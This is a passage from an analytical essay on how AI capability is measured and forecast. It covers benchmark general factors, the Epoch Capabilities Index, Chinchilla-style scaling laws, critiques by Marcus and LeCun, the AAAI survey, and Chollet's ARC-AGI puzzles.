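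Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a proxy for model size. A conventional analysis of the 19 tasks gave one factor with 72% of the shared variance. Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size and uses S-shaped curves instead of straight lines, gave two large factors with 41% and 36%. But dropping size while keeping the curves gave almost the same split. The change of curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, with the correction for size contributing little.

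It is also unclear that a link with model size should count against the general factor. Someone who accepts the scaling premise expects a larger model to be better at nearly everything, and so would predict a general factor that rises with size. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, examined more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard of open models. Their preferred structure had one strong general factor plus a smaller factor for each of the six benchmarks. The general factor rose reliably with the number of parameters, even after they allowed for who had submitted a model and how that person had tuned it. The benchmark-specific factors hardly changed with size, except the one for a test of broad knowledge.

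The 4,000 entries provide less evidence than their number suggests, because many are adjusted or merged copies of a few underlying models. Hardy and colleagues grouped entries by contributor to account for this, but that probably doesn't identify all the related models.

### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer's title refers to a rise and fall. The results below cover four successive periods on four benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programming tasks.

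| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the peak to every laboratory enlarging the same sort of model at the time, and the fall to specialisation. The last group includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra inference compute to reason at length before answering. A second component seemed to separate skill at this kind of search from breadth of recall.

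Four models are far too few to establish this, as Krakauer acknowledges. Small groups of models produce large first components by chance. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models in the preceding period, destroying any real connection between the tests, the first component still explained at least 64% of the variance about one time in twenty. With four models and four unrelated tests, a share of around 60% would be typical. The final figure therefore gives almost no information about how much of the general factor remains.

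The fall from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, on five benchmarks, is better evidence, but each of those groups has only seven models. Rising scores could also explain the fall, since the average on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80%. As models approach full marks, the remaining differences between them depend more on luck and faulty questions, so correlations fall even if abilities are as closely connected as before.

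Krakauer also subtracts the first component and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, which he takes as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. This inference is mistaken, or at least much too quick. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a high remainder on one test has to be offset by low ones on others. For five tests with similar remaining variance, this forces an average correlation of about −1/4, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The individual correlations are more informative than the average, since competition mathematics still correlates positively with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic with programming.

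### Tests that nobody trained for

A better way to tell the deep world from the contingent one would be to check whether an ability that developers have not worked on rises with the rest. Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and checking its correlation with general capability. But outsiders don't know what developers trained on, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make such failures look more common than they are.

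Epoch AI's evidence for the contingent world is its second component, which it calls "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. These models were good at tasks that require acting over many steps, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this does not seem to have made its models exceptional at mathematics. The component is only borderline statistically significant, and Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence.

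Hardy and colleagues found something similar in the effects of tuning models after pretraining. Models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the factor specific to an instruction-following test, but worse on the factor specific to a test of reasoning about long stories. If a single ability determined all the scores, tuning should not push two of them in opposite directions. But the study compared existing models made by different people, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways. Training copies of one model on a different skill each, then measuring what else improved, could provide stronger evidence.

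Haznitrama and colleagues came closest to using unfamiliar tests. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on patients and gave them to ten models, the newest from late 2025. In one, the model searches a set of boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes it has already ruled out. Several models that managed this in text scored close to zero on the harder version when the boxes appeared only as a picture. Adding text to the picture raised GPT-5's score from 0.631 to 0.989, although the text contained no new information. Eleven human volunteers scored 0.878 on the harder picture version from memory and did better with a record of their earlier moves.

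Yet the models' average over all three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, as a general factor would predict. A set of picture puzzles in which the model completes a visual pattern was an exception, with a correlation of 0.09. With at most ten models, that result is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.6 and 0.7. The study clearly shows that models can have very uneven skills even when there is a strong general factor. It does not establish whether models that are better at familiar tasks are usually better at unfamiliar ones too. The tests may also have been familiar to the models, since versions of all three have been in use for decades.

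### The Epoch Capabilities Index

For practical purposes, Epoch AI treats general capability as a single number. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) originally combined 39 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the index began using seven more in the summer of 2026. On each benchmark, a model with index *C* has an expected score of 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), an S-shaped curve where *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the curve's steepness. A model whose index equals the difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 0.1, a model 10 points higher should score 73%, and one 20 points higher should score 88%.

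A program estimates all the indices, difficulties and slopes together from the available scores, so Epoch AI can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 126. Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 on its September 2026 page about that model.

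In theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that the size of the steps comes from modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The objection is correct, and Notes from the Circus raised the same one about intelligence in general. Epoch AI could stretch the scale exponentially and adjust the curves to match without changing any expected score. When the index was new, five points corresponded to about a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete in tests by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, so the same improvement was linear in index points and exponential in task length.

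The index is more reliable for ranking models, although a single rank can hide specialised ability. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and it warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field. Small differences between the top models are also unreliable. When Hardy and colleagues ranked their open models by the estimated general factor, only one of those in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, though about 90% stayed in the top tenth.

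### What proponents and sceptics can claim

Proponents can fairly say that "more capable" has a measurable meaning for language models. A model that does well on one standard test will probably do well on others, even when compared only with models of the same date. This correlation is stronger than Pinker's picture of separate gadgets would suggest. It also helps with forecasting. Working only from weaker models, Ruan and colleagues used components extracted from simple benchmark scores to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

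*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring generality as a model's expected performance over a range of tasks, without assuming that a hidden quantity called intelligence, or any other particular cause, produces that performance. This measure is enough to say that one model is broadly better than another, but not to predict performance on a task outside the range, because that requires knowing why scores on the known tasks are correlated.

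Sceptics can fairly say that nobody has shown that the cause is a single ability, and that a model can have a high average score and still be very weak in one area. If the contingent account is right, progress will remain broad only while developers keep paying for data and compute in each field. An ability that nobody pays to improve could lag far behind, which matters if a catastrophe would require that ability.

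But the sceptic can't infer that dangerous abilities will appear only when someone trains for them. Even in Thomson's model, improving one skill raises every score that depends on it. Finding flaws in one's own program takes many of the same skills as finding them in somebody else's, so a company that trained an AI only to program better could also make it better at hacking.

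## Is scaling enough? Scaling laws and the predicted wall

Language models have become better at nearly everything at once, and much of that improvement came with larger models and more text. The scaling premise is that continuing to increase both will be enough to produce general intelligence. Its main support is a set of formulas called scaling laws, which predict how much better a model will get at guessing text as its developers use more compute. Sceptics mostly accept that the formulas describe past results, but they doubt that better guessing will lead to general intelligence, or they expect the text or the money to run out first.

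### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by later standards. The researchers measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. Loss is the average of −ln *p* per token, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. It followed a power law, meaning that multiplying the size, data or compute by a given factor cut the loss by about the same percentage each time. With plenty of data, doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Doubling the compute, if used optimally, cut it by about 3%. Making a network deeper or wider without changing its parameter count hardly affected the loss.

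Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends bending, though they noted that the curve must flatten before loss reaches zero. They advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

This advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that model size and training text should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times for a tenfold increase in compute. They traced part of the earlier mistake to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Lowering it towards the end of training improves the model. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run and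 took the results for shorter runs from partway through, before the learning rate had fully dropped, so those runs looked worse than they should have.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and it trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and by more than seven points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects. Because the amount of compute had barely changed, nearly all of this gain came from research into how to use it.

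Their formula for the loss is

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

- *L* is the predicted loss at the end of pretraining.
- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.
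- *A*, *B*, α and β are constants fitted to the results of real training runs. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the two extra losses shrink.

The advice to grow both equally follows from the formula. Compute is about 6*ND*, so a developer with a fixed budget who makes the model 1% larger must train it on about 1% less text. The size term then shrinks by about α% and the text term grows by about β%. At the best split, the two changes cancel. If α and β are nearly equal, the best *N* and *D* both grow as the square root of compute.

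### What ten times the compute buys

The constants published in 2022 were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. For Gopher it gives 1.99, which is higher because Gopher's larger text term outweighs its smaller size term.

With ten times Chinchilla's compute, a developer could increase parameters and data by the same factor and train a 221-billion-parameter model on 4.4 trillion tokens. Its loss would be 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118, or about 1.86. A model with loss *L* typically assigns the actual next token a probability of e^(−*L*), so that probability would rise from 14.4% to 15.5%. A perfect predictor, with a loss of 1.69, would reach only 18.5%.

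Sceptics can point out that ten times the compute lowers the loss by 4%. Proponents can add that this removes 29% of the avoidable loss, the part above *E*, and that a hundred times the compute would halve it. Both descriptions are accurate, and the formula doesn't show which matters more.

It also isn't clear how much avoidable loss remains. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed data for 240 of the training runs from the colours of the points in a published graph and refitted the formula. They got *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original lead authors confirmed, and rounding had made the published constants less accurate. The new constants give a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.92 for ten times the compute. They also lower the estimate of Chinchilla's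 avoidable loss by more than a third, from 0.25 to 0.16.

However, the correction supported the main advice. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted Chinchilla's own figure of 20, while the new ones imply about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds that the key results hold under three different ways of counting parameters. Developers often depart from the rule anyway. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on much more text is cheaper to run afterwards.

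The formula is less reliable for runs much larger than those it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that it describes Hoffmann's full set of runs well, but that when fitted only to the smaller runs, it predicts larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local fits to data, whose slopes can differ between ranges. Scaling laws are good evidence that the next model will have a lower loss, but much weaker evidence about a model with a million times the compute.

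### From loss to abilities

We could forecast loss perfectly and still know little about what a model can do, because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is predictable only by working through a difficult argument, and that a new model gives these tokens a probability of 90%, where the old model gave them 1%. This would be a huge improvement in reasoning, but the average loss would fall by only ln(90)/10,000, or about 0.00045. That is less than a hundredth of the fall produced by ten times the compute in the Chinchilla example.

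In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger models have and smaller ones lack. In tests such as multi-digit arithmetic, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply. If abilities appear like this, nobody can predict them by extending a line from smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps are a "mirage" created by how researchers score the tests. If an answer is ten tokens long, the test gives no credit unless all ten are right, and errors are independent, then steady gains in accuracy per token can look like a sudden jump in the score.

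| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that improves steadily on each token seems to acquire the ability suddenly. If researchers give partial credit, much of the jump disappears.

Schaeffer's reply shows that scores can jump without a sudden change in the model. This only partly solves the forecasting problem, because eight correct tokens out of ten are useless to someone who needs the whole answer. Similarly, a cyber attack in which every step has to work fails if any one step fails, so a dangerous ability could look absent until shortly before it arrives. Measuring success at each step would give forecasters more warning. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, which suggests that such forecasts are possible, at least over a moderate range.

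### Marcus and the missing symbols

Gary Marcus has been predicting a wall since before large language models existed. In *Deep Learning*, he wrote that the technique of training large neural networks on data "may well be approaching a wall", as he had anticipated in 2012. MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) reports that the paper identified ten hurdles, including the need for enormous amounts of data and a failure to generalise.

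He applied the argument to scaling in a March 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He wrote that scale had improved the prediction of words, which he distinguished from comprehension. He compared scaling laws to Moore's law, a trend in chip production that held for decades and then arguably slowed. He thought returns might already be diminishing, and cited work from DeepMind and Google in which larger models did little better on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

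Marcus thinks the missing mechanism is symbol manipulation. A program that contains the rule *x* = *y* + 2 gives the right answer for any *y*, whereas a network that has learned from examples may do well on similar cases and fail on unfamiliar ones. His best evidence was a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time so that players can't memorise the map. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. Marcus argued for hybrids that combine neural networks with symbolic rules.

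If a part is missing, certain failures will persist however much compute developers add. That makes this claim easier to test than a general feeling that progress must slow down.

### LeCun and the world model

LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, objects to language models, not to neural networks in general. International Business Times' *Firms And Researchers At Odds Over Superhuman AI* reports that in early 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that making language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI.

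His main reason is that a language model has no proper world model, by which he means an internal simulation that predicts the results of the system's actions. People learn that a glass pushed off a table will fall by watching and handling things, and LeCun doubts that text contains enough of the same information. He favours systems that learn from video and predict an abstract description of what comes next.

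There is some evidence that networks trained on sequences form models of simple worlds. Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. They could then reconstruct the position of the pieces from the network's internals. This refutes the claim that next-token prediction can never produce a world model. But it doesn't show that a network could learn physics as well as a toddler from text alone, because the moves in Othello completely determine the board, whereas a written description of a kitchen leaves out nearly everything about it.

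LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, the chance that it produces 1,000 tokens without an error is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. This argument assumes that mistakes can't be undone, so it doesn't apply to a model that notices an error and goes back, or that uses a program to check each step. The enormous proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would have been impossible if one early error had ruined everything after it.

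### The supply of text

Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, wrote his essay as a debate between invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic warns at the end of 2023 that developers will run out of high-quality text within a year. He estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper would take about 10³⁵ FLOP to train. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on *D* tokens takes 6 × *D* × *D*/20, or 0.3*D*², FLOP, so such a model would need about 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens. The Skeptic says this is 100,000 times more than exists, which implies a supply of roughly six trillion tokens.

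The Skeptic himself calls the scaling curves behind his estimate "handwavy", and the shortage would be smaller if developers repeated text or trained on video. But the problem does not depend on the exact number, because under Hoffmann's rule every hundredfold increase in compute needs ten times as much text, and the amount people write does not grow tenfold every few years.

The Believer answered that models could produce their own training data. Once a model solved a hard problem one time in 100, developers could reward the successful attempt, and the success rate might rise to ten in 100 and then 90. The Skeptic replied that reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model already has, and that nobody had yet shown it could add new ones. Patel thought scaling would be in serious trouble if such methods failed.

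The Skeptic also argues that the method must be generalising badly, because GPT-4 was trained on text that would take a person 20,000 years to read and, according to him, still reasoned poorly. The Believer answers that people start with a genome shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which is also a kind of training. This seems a fair reply to the comparison with a newborn baby, but it doesn't increase the supply of text for training models.

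### The price of each gain

The philosopher Toby Ord has emphasised how much more compute each further improvement takes. By Kaplan's law, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Hoffmann's formula gives only a hundredfold increase, mainly because that figure is for halving the avoidable loss, the part that a better model could remove, rather than the whole loss. On either measure, steady improvement requires exponentially growing compute.

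The Believer in Patel's essay estimates that the world could build a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute for less than 1% of its annual output. By Hoffmann's formula, a model trained with 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute would still have about a quarter of Chinchilla's avoidable loss. Nobody can tell from the formula whether such a model could do a scientist's job.

Falling costs make the problem much less severe. Even at the lower of Genewein's growth rates, a fixed budget would buy a hundred times as much effective compute after about three years. Ord's argument is therefore strongest against the idea that developers can keep up their recent pace just by spending more. They also need chips and methods to keep improving, which nobody can guarantee.

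### The trophies on the table

GPT-4 was an early test of the sceptics' claims. Alexander recalls that one example in his 2022 dispute with Marcus was a question that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong: if someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, how many are there? Marcus and Ernest Davis had collected many such failures. When they told GPT-3 about a person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, it continued the story by saying that the person drank the mixture and died. Marcus took the errors as signs of a missing mechanism. Alexander predicted that GPT-4 and GPT-5 would avoid them simply because they would be larger, while Pinker guessed that the errors would continue.

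GPT-4 arrived in March 2023 and could add the trophies. Alexander took part in the dispute he describes, but the evidence supports him on this point. By Patel's account, GPT-4 was about a hundredfold scale-up of GPT-3. It was not a clean test of scale, because developers had also begun to train models on human feedback, and some of Marcus's published examples may have ended up in the training text. Neither explains why such errors became so much rarer on unpublished questions.

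Pinker made the same kind of bet again in 2023. Alexander quotes him pointing out that current models could not work out that a person who was alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon. Patel notes that Pinker found another common-sense error in ChatGPT, which GPT-4 corrected within a month. These failures were real, but it was a mistake to treat a current model's failures as evidence of a permanent limit.

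Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. On that reading, GPT-4 did not refute the essay, because it was not AGI. But the essay also suggested that returns were perhaps already diminishing, a year before one of the largest improvements so far, and that suggestion now looks wrong. Proponents have made bad forecasts too. The essay opens with one from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Six years later, deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist.

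### GPT-4.5 and the turn to reinforcement learning

A harder test for proponents came in February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest chat model up to then. OpenAI had made it mainly by scaling up pretraining, and reported that it scored about 37% on the AIME mathematics contest, compared with 9% for the older GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, scored 87%.

More pretraining had clearly helped, since the score rose fourfold, but it had become an inefficient way to improve this sort of ability. By then OpenAI had been selling reasoning models for several months. When it introduced the first, o1, in September 2024, it reported that accuracy rose steadily with more RL and also with more inference compute. Developers had found two more things to scale, and they moved much of their effort to these.

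Both sides could claim support from this. When the interviewer for Communications of the ACM observed that several people in the field now agreed that language models had reached diminishing returns, Marcus replied that he had been saying so since 2022. Patel's Believer had described the solution in 2023, almost exactly as developers later implemented it. The Skeptic's claim that nobody had used RL to add to a model's abilities is harder to judge. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, so training that makes it succeed on the first try may only have made a latent ability reliable. But if the original success rate was one in a billion, it makes little practical sense to say that the model could already solve the problem.

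The new methods also have limits. RL needs a way to score outputs, and a program can check a proof or software far more easily than a business plan or a theory of history. A company pays for pretraining once and spreads the expense over all its users, but it pays for the inference compute used in long reasoning every time someone asks a question. Ord has also made this point. An impressive result may therefore be too expensive to repeat often.

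### The mathematics of 2026

Patel's Believer asked why anyone should expect a stubborn limit between mediocre and advanced reasoning when models had already passed several supposed lower limits. The mathematical results of 2026 are the best evidence that no such limit exists, at least in mathematics, though some have been independently checked much more thoroughly than others.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is the strongest case. Alpöge developed it with Claude, and a computer has checked every step in Lean, so confidence in the result doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. It is less certain how much credit the model deserves, because an expert mathematician worked with it throughout.

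A number theory paper gives more information about how humans and AI divided the work. An autonomous run of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof of the paper's opening theorem, and a similar run proved another. For a third theorem, the human authors supplied a central construction and suggested two of the supporting lemmas. They then wrote and reviewed the final proofs, starting from the model's versions. A language model could therefore find a publishable proof without step-by-step help, but the authors still took responsibility for its correctness.

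Alexander also mentions in passing, as an example of progress, that an internal OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 "recently solved Navier-Stokes", a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. He cites no independent check, so the remark adds little to the certified result.

Marcus had written that deep-learning systems excel at interpolating between examples they have seen but often do poorly on new ones. A proof that mathematicians failed to find for more than 160 years is hard to describe as interpolation, so these results count heavily against any version of his argument that rules out abstract reasoning in a trained network.

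Marcus can also claim some support from these results. Lean is a symbolic system of exactly the kind he defends, and a language model that writes formal steps for Lean to check forms a hybrid with it. He could say that the hybrid succeeded where a network alone would have gone wrong. But he had expected researchers to build the symbolic machinery into AI because networks could not manage symbols well enough, and the models learned to write in Lean largely from examples. His advice to build hybrids has held up better than his claims about what networks can't learn.

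AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 barely weakens LeCun's position. Mathematics is an ideal subject for reinforcement learning because it takes place entirely in symbols, a program can check the answers, and it doesn't require predicting how physical objects behave. A sceptic can accept all of that progress and still doubt that the same methods will produce a good plumber or a reliable laboratory scientist.

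### Three meanings of "scaling alone"

People who argue about whether scaling is enough often have different claims in mind.

1. *Pretraining only.* Larger models and more text will lead to AGI.
2. *All compute, same design.* Compute of every kind, including RL and inference, will lead to AGI on roughly the present type of network.
3. *Compute and research.* Growing compute will lead to AGI if researchers also keep finding better methods.

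The pretraining claim has failed as a forecast of how progress would happen. It could still be true in principle, since nobody has trained a model with 10³⁵ FLOP and shown that it falls short. But developers who had strong incentives to keep scaling pretraining found something that worked better, and they no longer rely on pretraining alone. Marcus and the Skeptic were largely right about this, though the limit was well above where Marcus had suggested.

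Nobody has confirmed or refuted the claim about all compute and the same design. Reasoning models and the mathematics of 2026 support it. It would be weakened if RL and inference compute kept growing while performance stopped improving, or if the next large advance required something like LeCun's video-trained systems. Outsiders may find it hard to tell, because companies keep their methods secret. Patel quotes a friend at a leading laboratory who complained that nothing worth reading is published any more. Gopher and Chinchilla used nearly the same compute but had very different results, so an observer could easily mistake a better method for the effect of scale.

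The claim about compute and research can hardly be false unless progress stops. If a laboratory reached AGI by adding Marcus's symbolic rules or LeCun's world model, that would count as research, and the claim would still be true. Patel's 70% estimate for AGI by 2040 through "scaling + algorithmic progress + hardware advances" is the same kind of claim, though it would count against his estimate if AGI had not arrived by then. Alexander's prediction that each GPT will be better than the last is similarly hard to refute, because OpenAI decides which model to call GPT-9 and could build it with almost any method.

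Much of the disagreement between Marcus and Alexander comes from this difference. Marcus was mostly attacking the idea that developers need only scale up existing systems, while Alexander is mostly defending the expectation that AI will keep improving by whatever means its developers find. Both could be right. Only Alexander's claim matters for whether AI eventually becomes dangerous, since a catastrophe does not depend on which method produced the machine. Marcus's claim matters for timing, because if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, its arrival can't be predicted from the growth of compute.

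### The AAAI survey

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in which 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The survey was part of a report on 17 topics that came out in March 2025, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

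News reports changed the question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* made it about scaling up large language models, and TechSpot made it about adding computing power and data to current models. The original wording is broader than Live Science's, since "current AI approaches" includes much besides language models. It is also vague enough that a respondent could have taken it to mean pretraining only, which most developers would by then have doubted too, or any use of compute on existing designs. Hardly anyone would have taken it to include research that had not happened yet. The 76% is therefore weak evidence about whether researchers expected AGI from compute and new methods together.

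The result also depends on who was surveyed. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports 475 participants, of whom 67% came from universities and 53% from North America. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* adds that 19% worked for companies. Since 76% of respondents were doubters and only 67% were academics, some doubters must have worked outside universities, but people at the laboratories that train the largest models were probably a small minority. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI risk at Cambridge, told AFP that researchers who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to go and work for the companies that rely on them. If so, a sample of academics will lean towards doubt and a sample of company staff towards confidence, so neither will give a neutral estimate.

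The answers also predate most of the evidence in this dispute. The panel worked between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, when reasoning models were only a few months old and no AI had helped to prove a major conjecture. Some respondents would probably answer differently now, though mathematical proofs have no bearing on one weakness mentioned in The Decoder's summary, a poor understanding of physical reality.

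Someone can doubt that scaling is enough and still think AI is dangerous. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who contributed to the AAAI report, told New Scientist that the vast investment in scaling seemed misplaced to him. He has also warned for years that AI more capable than people could escape human control.

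## Skill or intelligence? The ARC-AGI tests

More compute and data can raise a model's score on almost any test that its developers know about. François Chollet argues that a higher score does not necessarily mean the system is more intelligent. In 2019 he made his doubts about deep learning testable with a set of puzzles that people find fairly easy and that nobody could prepare for. AI systems have since come close to full marks on those puzzles and on a harder set, and one has done so on a third set under disputed conditions.

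### How to buy a skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet wrote that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like by building knowledge of a task into a system or by giving it unlimited training data. His extreme example is a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough stored situations, such a program could play any given video game well, but it would be helpless in a different one.

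OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, was a real example. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. For one task and one course of training, his formula gives a system the score

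ω · θ · *GD* / (*P* + *E*)

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that whoever is measuring places on reaching it.
- *GD* is generalisation difficulty, the share of a good solution that someone would still have to write after seeing the untrained system and the simplest program that does perfectly in training. It is zero if nothing more is needed.
- *P* is prior knowledge, the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
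- *E* is experience, the relevant new information that the system receives in training, relative to the length of the solution. A slow learner that needs to see the same thing repeatedly accumulates more of it.

Chollet measures *GD*, *P* and *E* by the lengths of computer programs. If the shortest good solution is 1,000 bits long, and someone who already has the untrained system needs only 800 more bits to produce that solution, then *P* is 0.2. The full definition averages the score over possible courses of training, counting failures as zero, and then over all the tasks in a chosen range. If two systems reach the same skill at the same difficulty, the one that needs twice as much prior knowledge and experience in total gets half the score.

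Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no program can find the length of the shortest program in every case, so the formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests. Chollet did not claim that his definition of intelligence was the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the ordinary idea of intelligence reduces to it.

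Like Pinker, he thought intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks. But he saw no reason why human efficiency should be the upper limit, so he did not share Pinker's conclusion that there will be no superintelligence.

Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, a system that could already do every task when it was switched on would score close to zero, because it would have nothing left to learn. If one of those tasks was breaking into power stations, the system could still be dangerous despite its low score. Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence matters more for predicting whether a system will cope with something its developers did not foresee.

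### A puzzle to solve

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI-1), consists of coloured grids. In one puzzle, a red object moves towards a blue object. In the miniature version below, R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and a dot is an empty cell.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R . . . B . | . . . R B . |
| Example 2 | . B . . . R | . B R . . . |
| Example 3 | R R . . . B | . . . R R B |
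| Test | B . . R R . | ? |

The answer is B R R . . . , because the red object slides towards the blue one until they touch. The rule "move red three cells towards blue" also fits all three examples, but in the test it would put red on top of blue. People dismiss that rule without much thought because they expect solid objects to stay separate. Chollet tried to make the puzzles depend only on expectations like this, which young children have about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

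The real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns in ten colours. A solver usually sees about three examples and must work out the whole answer grid, including its size. Chollet made 1,000 puzzles with different rules and kept 200 of them private. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who took the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

### From 20% to 97.5%, and from 0.5% to 62.7%

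Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach ARC. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation with Mike Knoop to run competitions and produce harder versions of the test.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Early 2024 | Best system of any kind | About 34% |
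| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Team ARChitects | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
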